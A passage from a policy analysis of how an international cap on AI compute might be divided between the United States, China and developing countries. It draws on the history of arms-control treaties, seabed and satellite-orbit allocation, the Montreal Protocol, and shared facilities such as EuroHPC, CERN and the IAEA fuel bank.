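An equal split of the extra value would not change the gap, so China would accept it however much it minded being behind. Under the 7-to-1 split, China gains 4.4 points but falls another 26 points behind. By Grieco's formula, it would refuse if k, the weight it puts on the gap, were more than about one-sixth. China could therefore turn down a deal that made it better off even if it cared far more about its own payoff than about the gap.

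The United States might refuse the equal split for the opposite reason. If American leaders think in ratios instead of differences, they would see their lead fall from 5.5:1 to 2.6:1, even though both countries gain the same amount.

In separate 1991 papers, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter less than Waltz and Grieco thought. Snidal showed that the problem is severe with two states but shrinks quickly as more take part, because a state that refuses a deal with one partner falls behind all the others who accept. Powell argued that states worry about a rival's gains only when the rival could turn them into a military threat. Where war is too destructive to be an option, states can cooperate for absolute gains.

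Both replies are more reassuring about trade than about AI compute. Two countries hold about four-fifths of the compute, and each fears that the other's lead in AI could become a military lead. But if a cap actually kept everyone from building the most dangerous systems, the remaining gap would matter less, so China would have more reason to accept an unequal share of a low cap than of a high one.

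### What the two governments said in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected the idea that weekend on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

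China's foreign ministry was no more welcoming. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the executives by condemning fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". He was milder the next day, when, according to a transcript on the Chinese portal Sina, he said that safeguards against loss of control should improve as the technology advances. But he also said that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel.

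Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. That complicates any attempt to repeat Hughes's method of first settling the main ratio among the largest holders. A country can have an equal vote and an unequal quota, as members of many international bodies do, but Chinese negotiators would probably ask why a state with equal standing should have a seventh of the compute.

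Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI's growth, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He also rejected any attempt at a global scheme to control AI, according to the transcript in Griffing's *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (2026).

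Two days later Xi Jinping visited the White House. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). He added that this was also China's position, according to *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Xi said the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, should not guard against each other, and should keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention slowing down.

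The U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would keep competing but share methods of testing advanced models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

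None of these statements mentions a compute ratio, so they are weak evidence of what share either government would accept. They do suggest that neither government currently prefers a limit to no deal. The list of outcomes also commits the two leaders to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Xi could find it hard to present a seven-to-one treaty at home as fitting that description.

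### Does China expect to fall behind?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib responded to the September debate in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), arguing that China will not sign an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. Chip export rules are one obvious way to do that.

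In the bargaining model, a threat works by lowering the other side's no-deal value. If restrictions cut China's no-deal value from 10 to 5 without lowering that of the United States, the US share rises from 72.5 to 75 and China's falls from 27.5 to 25. But if the restrictions also lower the US value by 5, through lost sales or Chinese retaliation, the split returns to 72.5 and 27.5. A threat that would hurt both sides equally does not change the split, but it gives both more reason to sign by making no deal worse for them.

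Goldstein and Salib's two claims are consistent only if Washington uses the threat to get China to sign, not to get a bigger share for itself. They expect China to refuse a deal that gives Washington a bigger share. The threat is also weaker if Beijing is already turning away American chips. Cutting off chipmaking equipment or rented computing power might hurt China more, but it would also give China another reason to build its own supply, which would later improve its position without a deal.

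AI Futures Project is more optimistic about China's willingness to accept unequal shares. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States has a clear lead in AI by 2029, and its advantage in compute will widen that lead. Without a deal, power would concentrate in American hands, so China has a strong reason to want one.

An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Beijing would see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial and humanoid robots, and many other technologies. The critic isn't sure that the American lead will grow, that eight months would be enough for American dominance, or that Chinese leaders would recognise the danger even if it were real. To accept such an invasive agreement, a rising and confident country would have to change its outlook greatly within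 a few years.

One of the scenario's creators replied that if China does catch up, or does not realise that a gap of months could be fatal, their argument about China's motives becomes much weaker. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally has more to gain from one.

That reply is right if the two governments agree on who is falling behind, but they may not. Suppose that without a deal Washington would actually get 55 and Beijing 10, but Washington believes it would get 70 and Beijing believes it would get 35. Together they expect 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about war. He argued that two states can fail to find a bargain that would benefit both because each has a private estimate of its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Trump's claim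 to be ahead "by a lot" and Beijing's limits on H200 imports both look more like confidence than fear. Better shared evidence about each country's compute and models might therefore improve the chances of a deal more than a cleverer formula would.

The critique also points to a weakness in how *AI 2040* enforces its deal. The plan lets each country destroy the other's AI chips if the other cheats, but a country that does so loses its own chips too. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China would have less to lose from mutual destruction, so the American government might refuse the arrangement. A very unequal division of compute would make this asymmetry worse.

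### Unequal missiles and equal tanks

The United States once accepted a lower limit than its rival in an arms agreement. The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 launchers on land and in submarines and the United States 1,710, about 73% as many.

President Nixon's negotiators accepted this because the agreement left out the weapons in which the United States was ahead. It had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and roughly twice as many warheads, and it had begun putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Without a deal, the United States would also have fallen further behind in launchers, the one thing the agreement limited, because it had no plans to build more during the five years while the Soviet Union was adding them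 every year.

The Senate approved the agreement, but within four months of the signing it also voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, which asked the president to seek a future treaty with no lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The next negotiations followed that principle. In 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceilings equal. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because President Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

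Japan's navy resented 60%, and American senators objected to 73% even though their country was arguably the stronger power. In both cases, domestic critics cared more about the headline number than the overall balance. A compute treaty that gave China 14% of the American quota would be much harder to defend. Negotiators could try to offset the difference, as they did in SALT I, for example by giving China a higher ceiling on humanoid robots if the treaty covered them too. Judging by what happened to SALT I, such offsets can get an agreement signed but may not satisfy critics for long.

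The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took the opposite approach, setting equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each group could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact countries had more weapons, so they had to destroy far more. Shares within each group could still be unequal. A single country could hold up to 13,300 tanks, which allowed the Soviet Union to keep about two-thirds of its group's total.

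The Soviet case shows that a leading power can agree to give up its lead. But Mikhail Gorbachev badly needed to cut military spending, and he was already losing control of Eastern Europe. American leaders are under no such pressure over compute, which earns money for the companies that own it.

Limits set for a whole bloc also depend on the bloc staying together. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came into force, and most of its members later joined NATO. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. If a compute treaty left out some countries, owners could move their chips there, and chips are much easier to ship than tanks.

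### Ways to make inequality easier to accept

Equal shares for the United States and China would remove the argument over which country ranks higher. But the United States now has 72% of the world's compute and China 10%, so if both had to come down to China's level, American owners would lose 86% of their compute. Countries have accepted very uneven cuts to reach an equal result before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which left both with none of the missiles the treaty covered. But those governments, like the naval powers of 1922, owned the weapons they destroyed, whereas private companies own much of the compute that would be cut.

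The two countries could instead reach parity by letting China catch up. If world sales keep growing at their recent rate, manufacturers will sell about 150 units in the next year, and China would need 62 of them, or about two-fifths, to match present American holdings. American consent would be a bigger obstacle than production. The United States would have to stop buying for a while and let a rival have those units, which is hard to imagine from a government that describes its lead as essential.

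Convergence by an agreed date would require smaller concessions at the start. The United States now has 88% of the two countries' combined compute. If its share fell steadily to 50% over ten years, it would have 69% after five, or 2.2 times China's. This would meet Goldstein and Salib's condition, since China would be in second place only temporarily. However, the United States would have more reason to leave as its lead shrank, and China would have accepted years of inequality in return for a promise. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, parity in ten years is worth little to the side that is behind, unless the cap is low enough to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage in the meantime.

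The United States could also pay China to accept less compute. In the example above, the 7-to-1 split of the extra value gave the United States 85.6 and China 14.4, so a side payment of 13.1 would restore the Nash result. Japan accepted the 60% ratio partly in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. The United States and China already trade economic concessions, and the September outcomes included a $30 billion arrangement for mutual tariff cuts.

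The form of payment would matter, though. Money does not help a government that fears military inferiority. Chipmaking machines would help, but they would also make China better off without a deal, so it could demand more at the next review. Access to American data centres would leave China vulnerable, because the United States could cut it off. A payment that Washington couldn't easily take back, such as a permanent tariff cut written into law, might be safest for both sides.

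The least ambitious option is to set equal limits only on the most dangerous uses of AI. The draft treaties by Miotti and Wasil and by Scher and colleagues do this, with the same ceiling on training runs for every country. Neither side has to accept a lower limit than the other or give up chips that it uses for ordinary business. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. The September and November talks about incidents and testing also suggest that such cooperation may be possible.

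Such a treaty would avoid the dispute over shares but not remove the inequality behind it. If both countries broke the limit on the same day, the one with seven times the compute could finish a forbidden training run in about a seventh of the time, provided it could link its chips together. China would still have reason to worry about the American stockpile, and to ask for a limit on it once the easier rules were in place.

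## Reserved shares for developing states: the seabed, satellite orbits and radio spectrum

If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, they would also limit the computing power available to about 190 other countries, most of which own hardly any AI chips. Quotas based on existing holdings would give those countries very little. One remedy is a reserved share, a part of the cap kept for states that cannot yet use or buy it. Governments have reserved seabed mining sites, satellite positions and radio frequencies in this way. In the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, they instead gave developing countries extra time to comply.

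### Money, access, chips and a vote

No cap on compute exists, so developing countries have not asked for a reserved share of one. They have asked for help building their own AI capacity, and above all for money. South Africa and other countries held out for a solidarity fund for AI during the 2024 negotiations on a UN digital agreement, TechCentral reported. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, also describes financing as a key point in the talks. In the final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, countries only asked the Secretary-General to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options".

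In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion from governments and philanthropists. Technology companies could add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. African governments had announced their own $60 billion fund at a summit in April 2025, but Guterres warned that several recent announcements of this kind did not identify a source of money.

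Requests for access are more modest and harder to measure. The Compact promises cooperation on "affordable compute resources", and the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 calls for investment in computing infrastructure. Guterres wanted every country to have a minimum amount of compute, open to public and private users, and suggested that companies donate cloud credits. At India's AI summit in February 2026, governments launched a charter on spreading AI, which The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for affordable access. The countries that signed the summit's declaration only took note of the charter, according to News On AIR (2026). In November, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres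 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Governments have rarely asked for chips specifically. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China proposed with more than 140 sponsors, mentions neither chips nor compute. It encourages the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the seller refuse. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. Fortune (2024) reported that when the Assembly adopted the resolution, China's ambassador criticised American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

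The request for a vote is the most consistent. The Compact calls for the "full and equal representation of all countries" in AI governance. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, asked for rules that represent all countries and meet the needs of the Global South. In September 2026 they repeated the general demand for a larger say in world decisions (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Guterres said there that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI governance dialogue, in July 2026, had never joined any discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the dialogue gives every country a voice (Xinhua,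 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A voice in a dialogue gives a country much less influence than a vote on quotas would.

These requests are small next to any plausible cap. If the Global Fund spent all of its $3 billion on H100s at their launch price, it would get about 88,000. Reserving 1% of a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents would set aside 200,000. Poor countries would therefore run out of money long before they used up their reserved share.

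Developing states might still want permission to compete in AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which analyzes the American export rule that gave most countries a fixed allocation, distinguishes between telling a country that it was never going to win and telling it that it may not try. CSIS expects the second message to cause resentment. A cap without reserved shares would send that message to most of the world.

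### The seabed: two sites of equal value

No state owns the ocean floor beyond national waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals there as the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica issues the rights to mine them. Most applicants want polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that lie under several kilometres of water.

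According to the International Seabed Authority (2024), an applicant from a developed state proposes a seabed area of up to 150,000 square kilometres that is rich enough for two mines. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority its survey data. The Authority then gives the applicant one part and reserves the other for developing states or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own.

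This is like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose, because an applicant who made one part richer would risk losing it. The applicant also pays to survey both parts, so a poor state can start with data it could not have afforded to collect. But the data are often sparse. Surveyors took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some blocks and up to 100 kilometres apart in others, so two sites of equal estimated value may differ greatly in actual value.

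The original convention would have given developing countries much more than reserved sites. It obliged miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and obliged governments to help finance its first mine. It also limited seabed production to protect mines on land. The United States and most other industrial countries stayed out, partly because of these terms. A second agreement in 1994 kept the reserved sites but dropped all three terms. Developing states now have to find technology on the open market, and the Enterprise has to begin mining through joint ventures. The company that gave up a site has first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. The United States still did not join, but most of the others did.

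By 2024, applicants had contributed 1,390,549 square kilometres of nodule sites to the reserve, an area somewhat larger than Peru. Contractors sponsored by developing countries had taken 502,411 square kilometres, or 36%. The Authority gives two figures for the area remaining, 60% and 69% of the area contributed. Some of the sites have been in the reserve since the late 1980s.

| Contractor | Sponsoring state | Reserved area (km²) | Owner or partner |
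| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marawa | Kiribati | 74,990 | Kiribati government |
| Blue Minerals Jamaica | Jamaica | 74,916 | private owners |
| Nauru Ocean Resources | Nauru | 74,830 | The Metals Company (Canada) |
| Tonga Offshore Mining | Tonga | 74,713 | The Metals Company (Canada) |
| China Minmetals | China | 72,745 | Chinese government |
| Cook Islands Investment Corporation | Cook Islands | 71,937 | Cook Islands government, with GSR (Belgium) |
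| Ocean Mineral Singapore | Singapore | 58,280 | Keppel (Singapore), with UK Seabed Resources |

Companies from rich countries own or share in four of these seven contractors, and those four hold 56% of the allocated area. Two of the companies have stakes in sites they had themselves given up to the reserve. GSR had contributed the whole area that the Cook Islands company now explores, and UK Seabed Resources had contributed Singapore's. China and Singapore, which had little need of a reserve to enter the industry, together hold a quarter of the allocated area, including the Singapore site already counted in the 56%. The sponsoring states can collect fees and would get payments if mining began, but the companies control the ships and most of the expertise.

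Nobody has mined a reserved site commercially under the Authority's rules. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining regulations, and the Authority missed the deadline. As of February 2026 it had approved no commercial mining under that clause, according to Greenpeace (2026), which opposes deep-sea mining. In April 2025 the US government ordered faster permits for mining in international waters, according to a student report from Columbia University (2025). Within days, The Metals Company applied for an American permit covering an area that includes ground its Nauruan subsidiary had explored. A state outside the treaty could thus let a company mine a site that the treaty reserves for others.

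For some other minerals, the Authority allowed applicants to offer a future stake in a joint venture instead of a second site. Every applicant for sulphide deposits took that option, and so did three of the four applicants for cobalt-rich crusts. If a compute treaty let technology companies either give up quota now or promise cloud access later, they would probably choose the promise.

A compute version of the two-site rule could apply whenever the cap rises. Suppose the cap rises by 4 million H100e, and every company from a rich country must match each unit it takes with a unit for the reserve. The reserve would get 2 million. If developing states used 36% of that, as on the seabed, 1.28 million H100e of quota would go unused. People who want to slow AI down might welcome that, but companies would have a strong incentive to find a developing state to sponsor them, as Nauru has done for seabed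 mining.

Chips are much easier than seabed to divide into equal lots, because two chips of the same model are practically identical. But idle chips lose their value quickly, whereas nodules will still be on the seabed in a century. CSIS uses an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip held in reserve for just under six years would have an eighth of the speed of a new one. The reserve should therefore hold quota rather than hardware, and should be a percentage of the cap so that it grows when the cap does.

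### Orbits and frequencies: the queue and the plan

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same place and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together, so good positions are scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates who may use them.

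In most frequency bands, the rule is first come, first served. A government files the details of a planned satellite, and anyone who files later has to avoid interfering with it. In the 1970s, developing countries objected that the best orbital positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) then set aside certain bands and divided them among countries in advance. Most of the world agreed on a plan for television satellites in 1977, and a plan for general communications followed in 1988. The later plan gives every country at least one orbital position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and coverage of its own territory, whether or not it has a satellite.

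The queue produced many "paper satellites", filings for satellites that nobody had firm plans to launch, because filing was cheap and an early place could be valuable. The ITU began to charge fees and require details of the manufacturer and launch company. It cancels a filing if no satellite is in use within seven years, and since 2013 a satellite has had to stay in position for 90 days to count as in use. In 2019 its members added milestones for large constellations in lower orbits. An operator must launch 10% of its satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five and all within seven, or lose rights to the rest.

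These reforms have not ended speculation. Andrew Falle and colleagues counted filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. Rwanda alone filed for more than 300,000, in a project connected with the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler.

In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, had joined the queue by filing for 16 orbital positions. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then ran most international satellites, accused it of speculation, and Tonga settled for six. A private company called Tongasat, part-owned by the king's daughter, leased positions to foreign operators and reportedly asked about $2 million a year for each. In 2008 and 2011 China paid Tonga about $50 million in connection with one position, and the government passed a large part of the money to Tongasat. Tonga's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the payments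 to Tongasat were unlawful.

Tonga's positions were in the open queue, not the reserved bands, and Tonga could offer operators coverage of much of Asia and the Pacific. Few poor countries have made nearly as much as Tonga from their guaranteed allotments, most of which have no satellite. An allotment covers only the country's own territory, which is often too small a market to pay for a satellite. Bolivia's first satellite cost about $300 million, and Bolivia borrowed most of that from China.

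The unused allotments also lost quality over time. ITU rules let operators add satellites in the reserved bands if they do not cause too much interference to existing allotments. In the television bands, a government that did not answer a request for its agreement within four months counted as having agreed. Many small ministries did not answer, and interference built up. In 2019 ITU members gave the worst-affected countries priority in applying for better positions, and more than 40 countries, most of them African, applied.

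In a compute treaty, a queue would favour the companies that could file the most plans on the first day. Deadlines could limit this, but they would have to be far shorter than the ITU's seven years, which is longer than the useful life of many AI chips. The American export framework of 2025 had a better rule, which limited licences to one year and required proof of a firm order.

A plan would protect latecomers better, provided that a state kept its unused quota even if it did not reply to a request for it. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a state may let foreigners use its quota, because a ban would leave many small states with quotas as useless to them as their orbital allotments. If negotiators allow foreign use, Tonga's experience suggests that the income should go into a public account.

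### Later deadlines for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave developing countries extra time instead of a reserved share. Americans were using more than a kilogram of CFCs per person a year. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years and increase its use up to that level in the meantime.

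China and India did not think this was enough, and stayed out until the other parties created a Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China and India had bargaining power because together they could have made enough CFCs to undo everyone else's cuts. Hardly any developing country except China could threaten to make advanced AI chips, so most would have to bargain with something else, such as an offer not to host data centres for companies that want to avoid the treaty.

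Developing countries made good use of the extra time. Rich countries had largely stopped using CFCs by 1996, while China expanded its production and became the world's largest producer. Developing countries then phased CFCs out by 2010. The fund has paid out more than $4 billion, with China receiving the most. Smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, but the ozone layer began to recover despite the delay.

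The same approach to compute would exempt countries below a certain amount per person. By the holdings used earlier, the United States has about 41 H100e per thousand people, China 1.4 and India about 0.05. If the threshold were 1 H100e per thousand people, India could grow to about 1.5 million H100e before any limit applied, while China would already be above the threshold. If it were 2 per thousand, China would count as a developing country and could add more than 800,000 H100e before reaching it. The United States would presumably reject the higher threshold, and China has usually insisted on its developing-country status.

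Even at the lower line of one H100e per 1,000 people, developing countries other than China, with about 5.5 billion people, could eventually hold 5.5 million H100e. That is over a quarter of a 20-million cap. Negotiators would have to set that amount aside from the start or accept that the cap would be exceeded.

Foreign companies would also use the exemption. CSIS cites projections from early 2025 that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with 628 megawatts leased to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A limit of 1 H100e per thousand people would allow Malaysia about 35,000 H100e, which need only about 50 megawatts. This limit would prevent Malaysia from becoming a haven, but it would also rule out most of the data-centre industry that Malaysia wants.

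The analogy with ozone protection is weakest in how the harm would arise. Damage to the ozone layer depended on total emissions over many years, so the world could tolerate some extra use of the chemicals by poor countries. If the danger from AI comes from a single very capable system, one exempt data centre could be enough to cause it.

### Electricity, money and a seller

Suppose a treaty reserved 5% of a 20-million-H100e cap and divided it equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Each would get about 7,500 H100e. In his report, Guterres similarly expects the minimum AI capacity to be about the same size in every country at first. India's share would be less than a tenth of what it already has. Dividing the reserve by population would give India more but leave the smallest states with almost nothing.

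Tonga would have the opposite problem. At launch prices, the chips alone would cost about $255 million, close to half of its annual GDP. Running them continuously, with cooling and other equipment, would take about 10 megawatts, more than the roughly 8 the whole country uses on average. Other poor states are larger but have similar difficulties. According to eTrade for all, only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and Guterres reports that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) argues that basic national infrastructure offers investors little profit at this stage, so governments need grants and low-risk loans to build it.

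Safety rules would also apply to these small allotments. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 7,500 H100s would take about a day and a half to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. Inspectors would therefore have to watch 134 national facilities as carefully as Google's. This is one argument for putting the reserve into fewer, shared centres.

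A reserved quota also gives a country permission to buy chips without obliging anyone to sell them. Nvidia could fill its largest orders first, and the US government could refuse an export licence. A 1994 agreement removed seabed miners' duty to sell their technology, and no ITU rule requires anyone to build a satellite for a country with an unused orbital position. A compute treaty could do better because few companies make AI chips. It could require each of them to offer, say, 5% of its output to holders of reserved quota at the price its largest customers pay. It could also require exporting governments to approve those sales unless inspectors found a breach. Buyers would still need money for the chips and electricity to run them.

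## Shared international computing centres as a guarantee of access

A reserved quota lets a poor country hold chips, but the country still needs money, electricity and a willing seller. Negotiators could instead assign the reserved part of the cap to computing centres that several states own or run together, and give each state computing time. Users would send in their work over the internet, as cloud customers do now. No such centre exists for the whole world, but European states share supercomputers, physicists from many countries share the particle accelerators at CERN near Geneva, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a common reserve of nuclear fuel. The supercomputers are open mainly to those who pay, CERN gives access to those with the best experiments, and the fuel reserve is for those who have lost their supplier.

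### EuroHPC: time in proportion to money

The EU and more than 30 states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU may pay up to half the cost of a top-class machine and 35% of a mid-range one. The EU's share of the computing time equals its share of the cost. The remaining time goes to the host state, or to a group of states that agree how to divide it.

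LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is an example. Half its computing time belongs to EuroHPC, and LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that each country in the consortium gets a share of the other half according to its contribution. CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI, lists ten partner countries besides Finland, including Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI's successor, a project of more than €612 million that starts work in the second half of 2027. Norway will get just over 3% of the machine, which is more computing power than Norway's best supercomputer provides. At the same rate, a country that could spare €1 million would get about a sixth of 1%, so a poor country would need somebody else to pay for its share.

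Researchers apply for time in the EU's half through open calls, and independent experts review the applications. Public bodies, publicly funded research projects and small companies developing new products can use the machines for free, but all except the small companies must share what they learn. Other commercial users pay market prices and may take no more than 20% of the EU's time. The governing board tracks how much time each state's users receive and can offer extra help to users who lack the skills to compete.

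The EU now brings in private money for the largest AI centres. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment in an "AI gigafactory", a site big enough to develop and run very large models. Participating states must at least match the EU's payment, and a consortium of companies and other bodies pays the rest of the capital cost and all the running costs. Governments again get computing time in proportion to their share of the capital cost. If the EU pays the full 17% and the states match it exactly, governments control about a third of the time.

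### CERN: paying by income, access by merit

At CERN, committees of physicists choose among proposed experiments on merit, regardless of how much the applicants' governments have paid. Physicists from non-member states take part too, though their institutes usually help pay for the detectors. Each member state's contribution depends on its net national income, averaged over recent years, and no member pays more than a quarter of the total. Each member has one vote on the governing council.

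Merit review would suit a poor country with good researchers much better than EuroHPC's rule. A poor country with few researchers would pay little and receive little. Merit review is also harder for AI than for physics. CERN's users all want to study particles, but a compute committee would have to compare a crop-disease model from Malawi with a hospital system from Peru and a chatbot from Indonesia.

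### Who can cut off a user

A state that hosts a pooled centre controls its electricity, its network connections and the local courts, so it could block users even if a treaty guaranteed their access. EuroHPC reduces this risk by owning the top-class machines and leaving only their operation to the host. EU law governs its hosting contracts, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. A state that has won the right to host one large machine must also wait five years before bidding for another of the new generation, which spreads the machines among more states. A worldwide pool could copy this rotation, but no court has comparable authority over the United States or China.

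The member states of a shared centre can be a bigger threat to a country's access than the host state. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France protect its premises from interference by either government. Yet after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states decided to end cooperation with Russia, and about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes lost their access in November 2024. CERN still kept its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow.

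Outsiders have even less protection under the new gigafactory rules. A body made up of the European Commission and the states that provide public money must approve any access agreement with foreign users that might raise concerns about EU security, interests or autonomy. An African government using such a centre could lose access if the body refused to renew its approval.

Suppliers are another source of pressure. Under the US government's November 2026 rule, a UN centre with many Chinese users would need either an American licence or non-American chips.

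A treaty could limit these powers by listing the only grounds for suspending access, such as a finding by inspectors that a user had broken the rules, and by placing machines in countries that belong to rival blocs. It could also require the other hosts to replace any hours that one host withheld. With five equal sites, a single host could then block only a fifth of a country's computing time, and only until the other hosts replaced it.

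### The IAEA fuel bank

The fuel bank exists specifically for countries that lose their supply. It holds low-enriched uranium, which most nuclear power stations use as fuel and only a few countries can produce. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, if the IAEA could raise another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and it was fully stocked by the end of 2019.

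According to the IAEA, a country can draw on the bank if exceptional circumstances disrupt its fuel supply and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. A political embargo is the obvious case, though the criteria don't mention politics. The country must have a full inspection agreement, and inspectors must have found no diversion of nuclear material in their latest report. The IAEA's board must also have no open questions about inspections in that country. The country pays the full cost of restocking before the uranium leaves, and may use it only as power-reactor fuel.

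These conditions protect a country from an unreliable seller but not from the board, which can delay a request by opening an inquiry. The country would also depend on Russia or China, because the bank is in landlocked Kazakhstan and shipments would normally have to cross one of them.

The bank is also small. Its 90 tonnes would fill one large reactor once or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA, while the world has about 450 reactors. Its size has kept it cheap. NucNet reports that donations of $150 million cover about 20 years of operation. The bank is mainly meant to reassure countries that they can get fuel. The Diplomat (2019) explains that countries confident of their supply should have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. A compute treaty that restricted chip factories or large national data centres could offer emergency computing time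 to provide similar reassurance.

Emergency compute would be less secure than a uranium reserve in one way, because a host can interrupt computing time at any moment, whereas uranium belongs to the buyer once it arrives. But unlike a uranium stockpile, a compute reserve could earn back much of its cost by running ordinary jobs until a country claimed it.

### Shared AI compute in 2026

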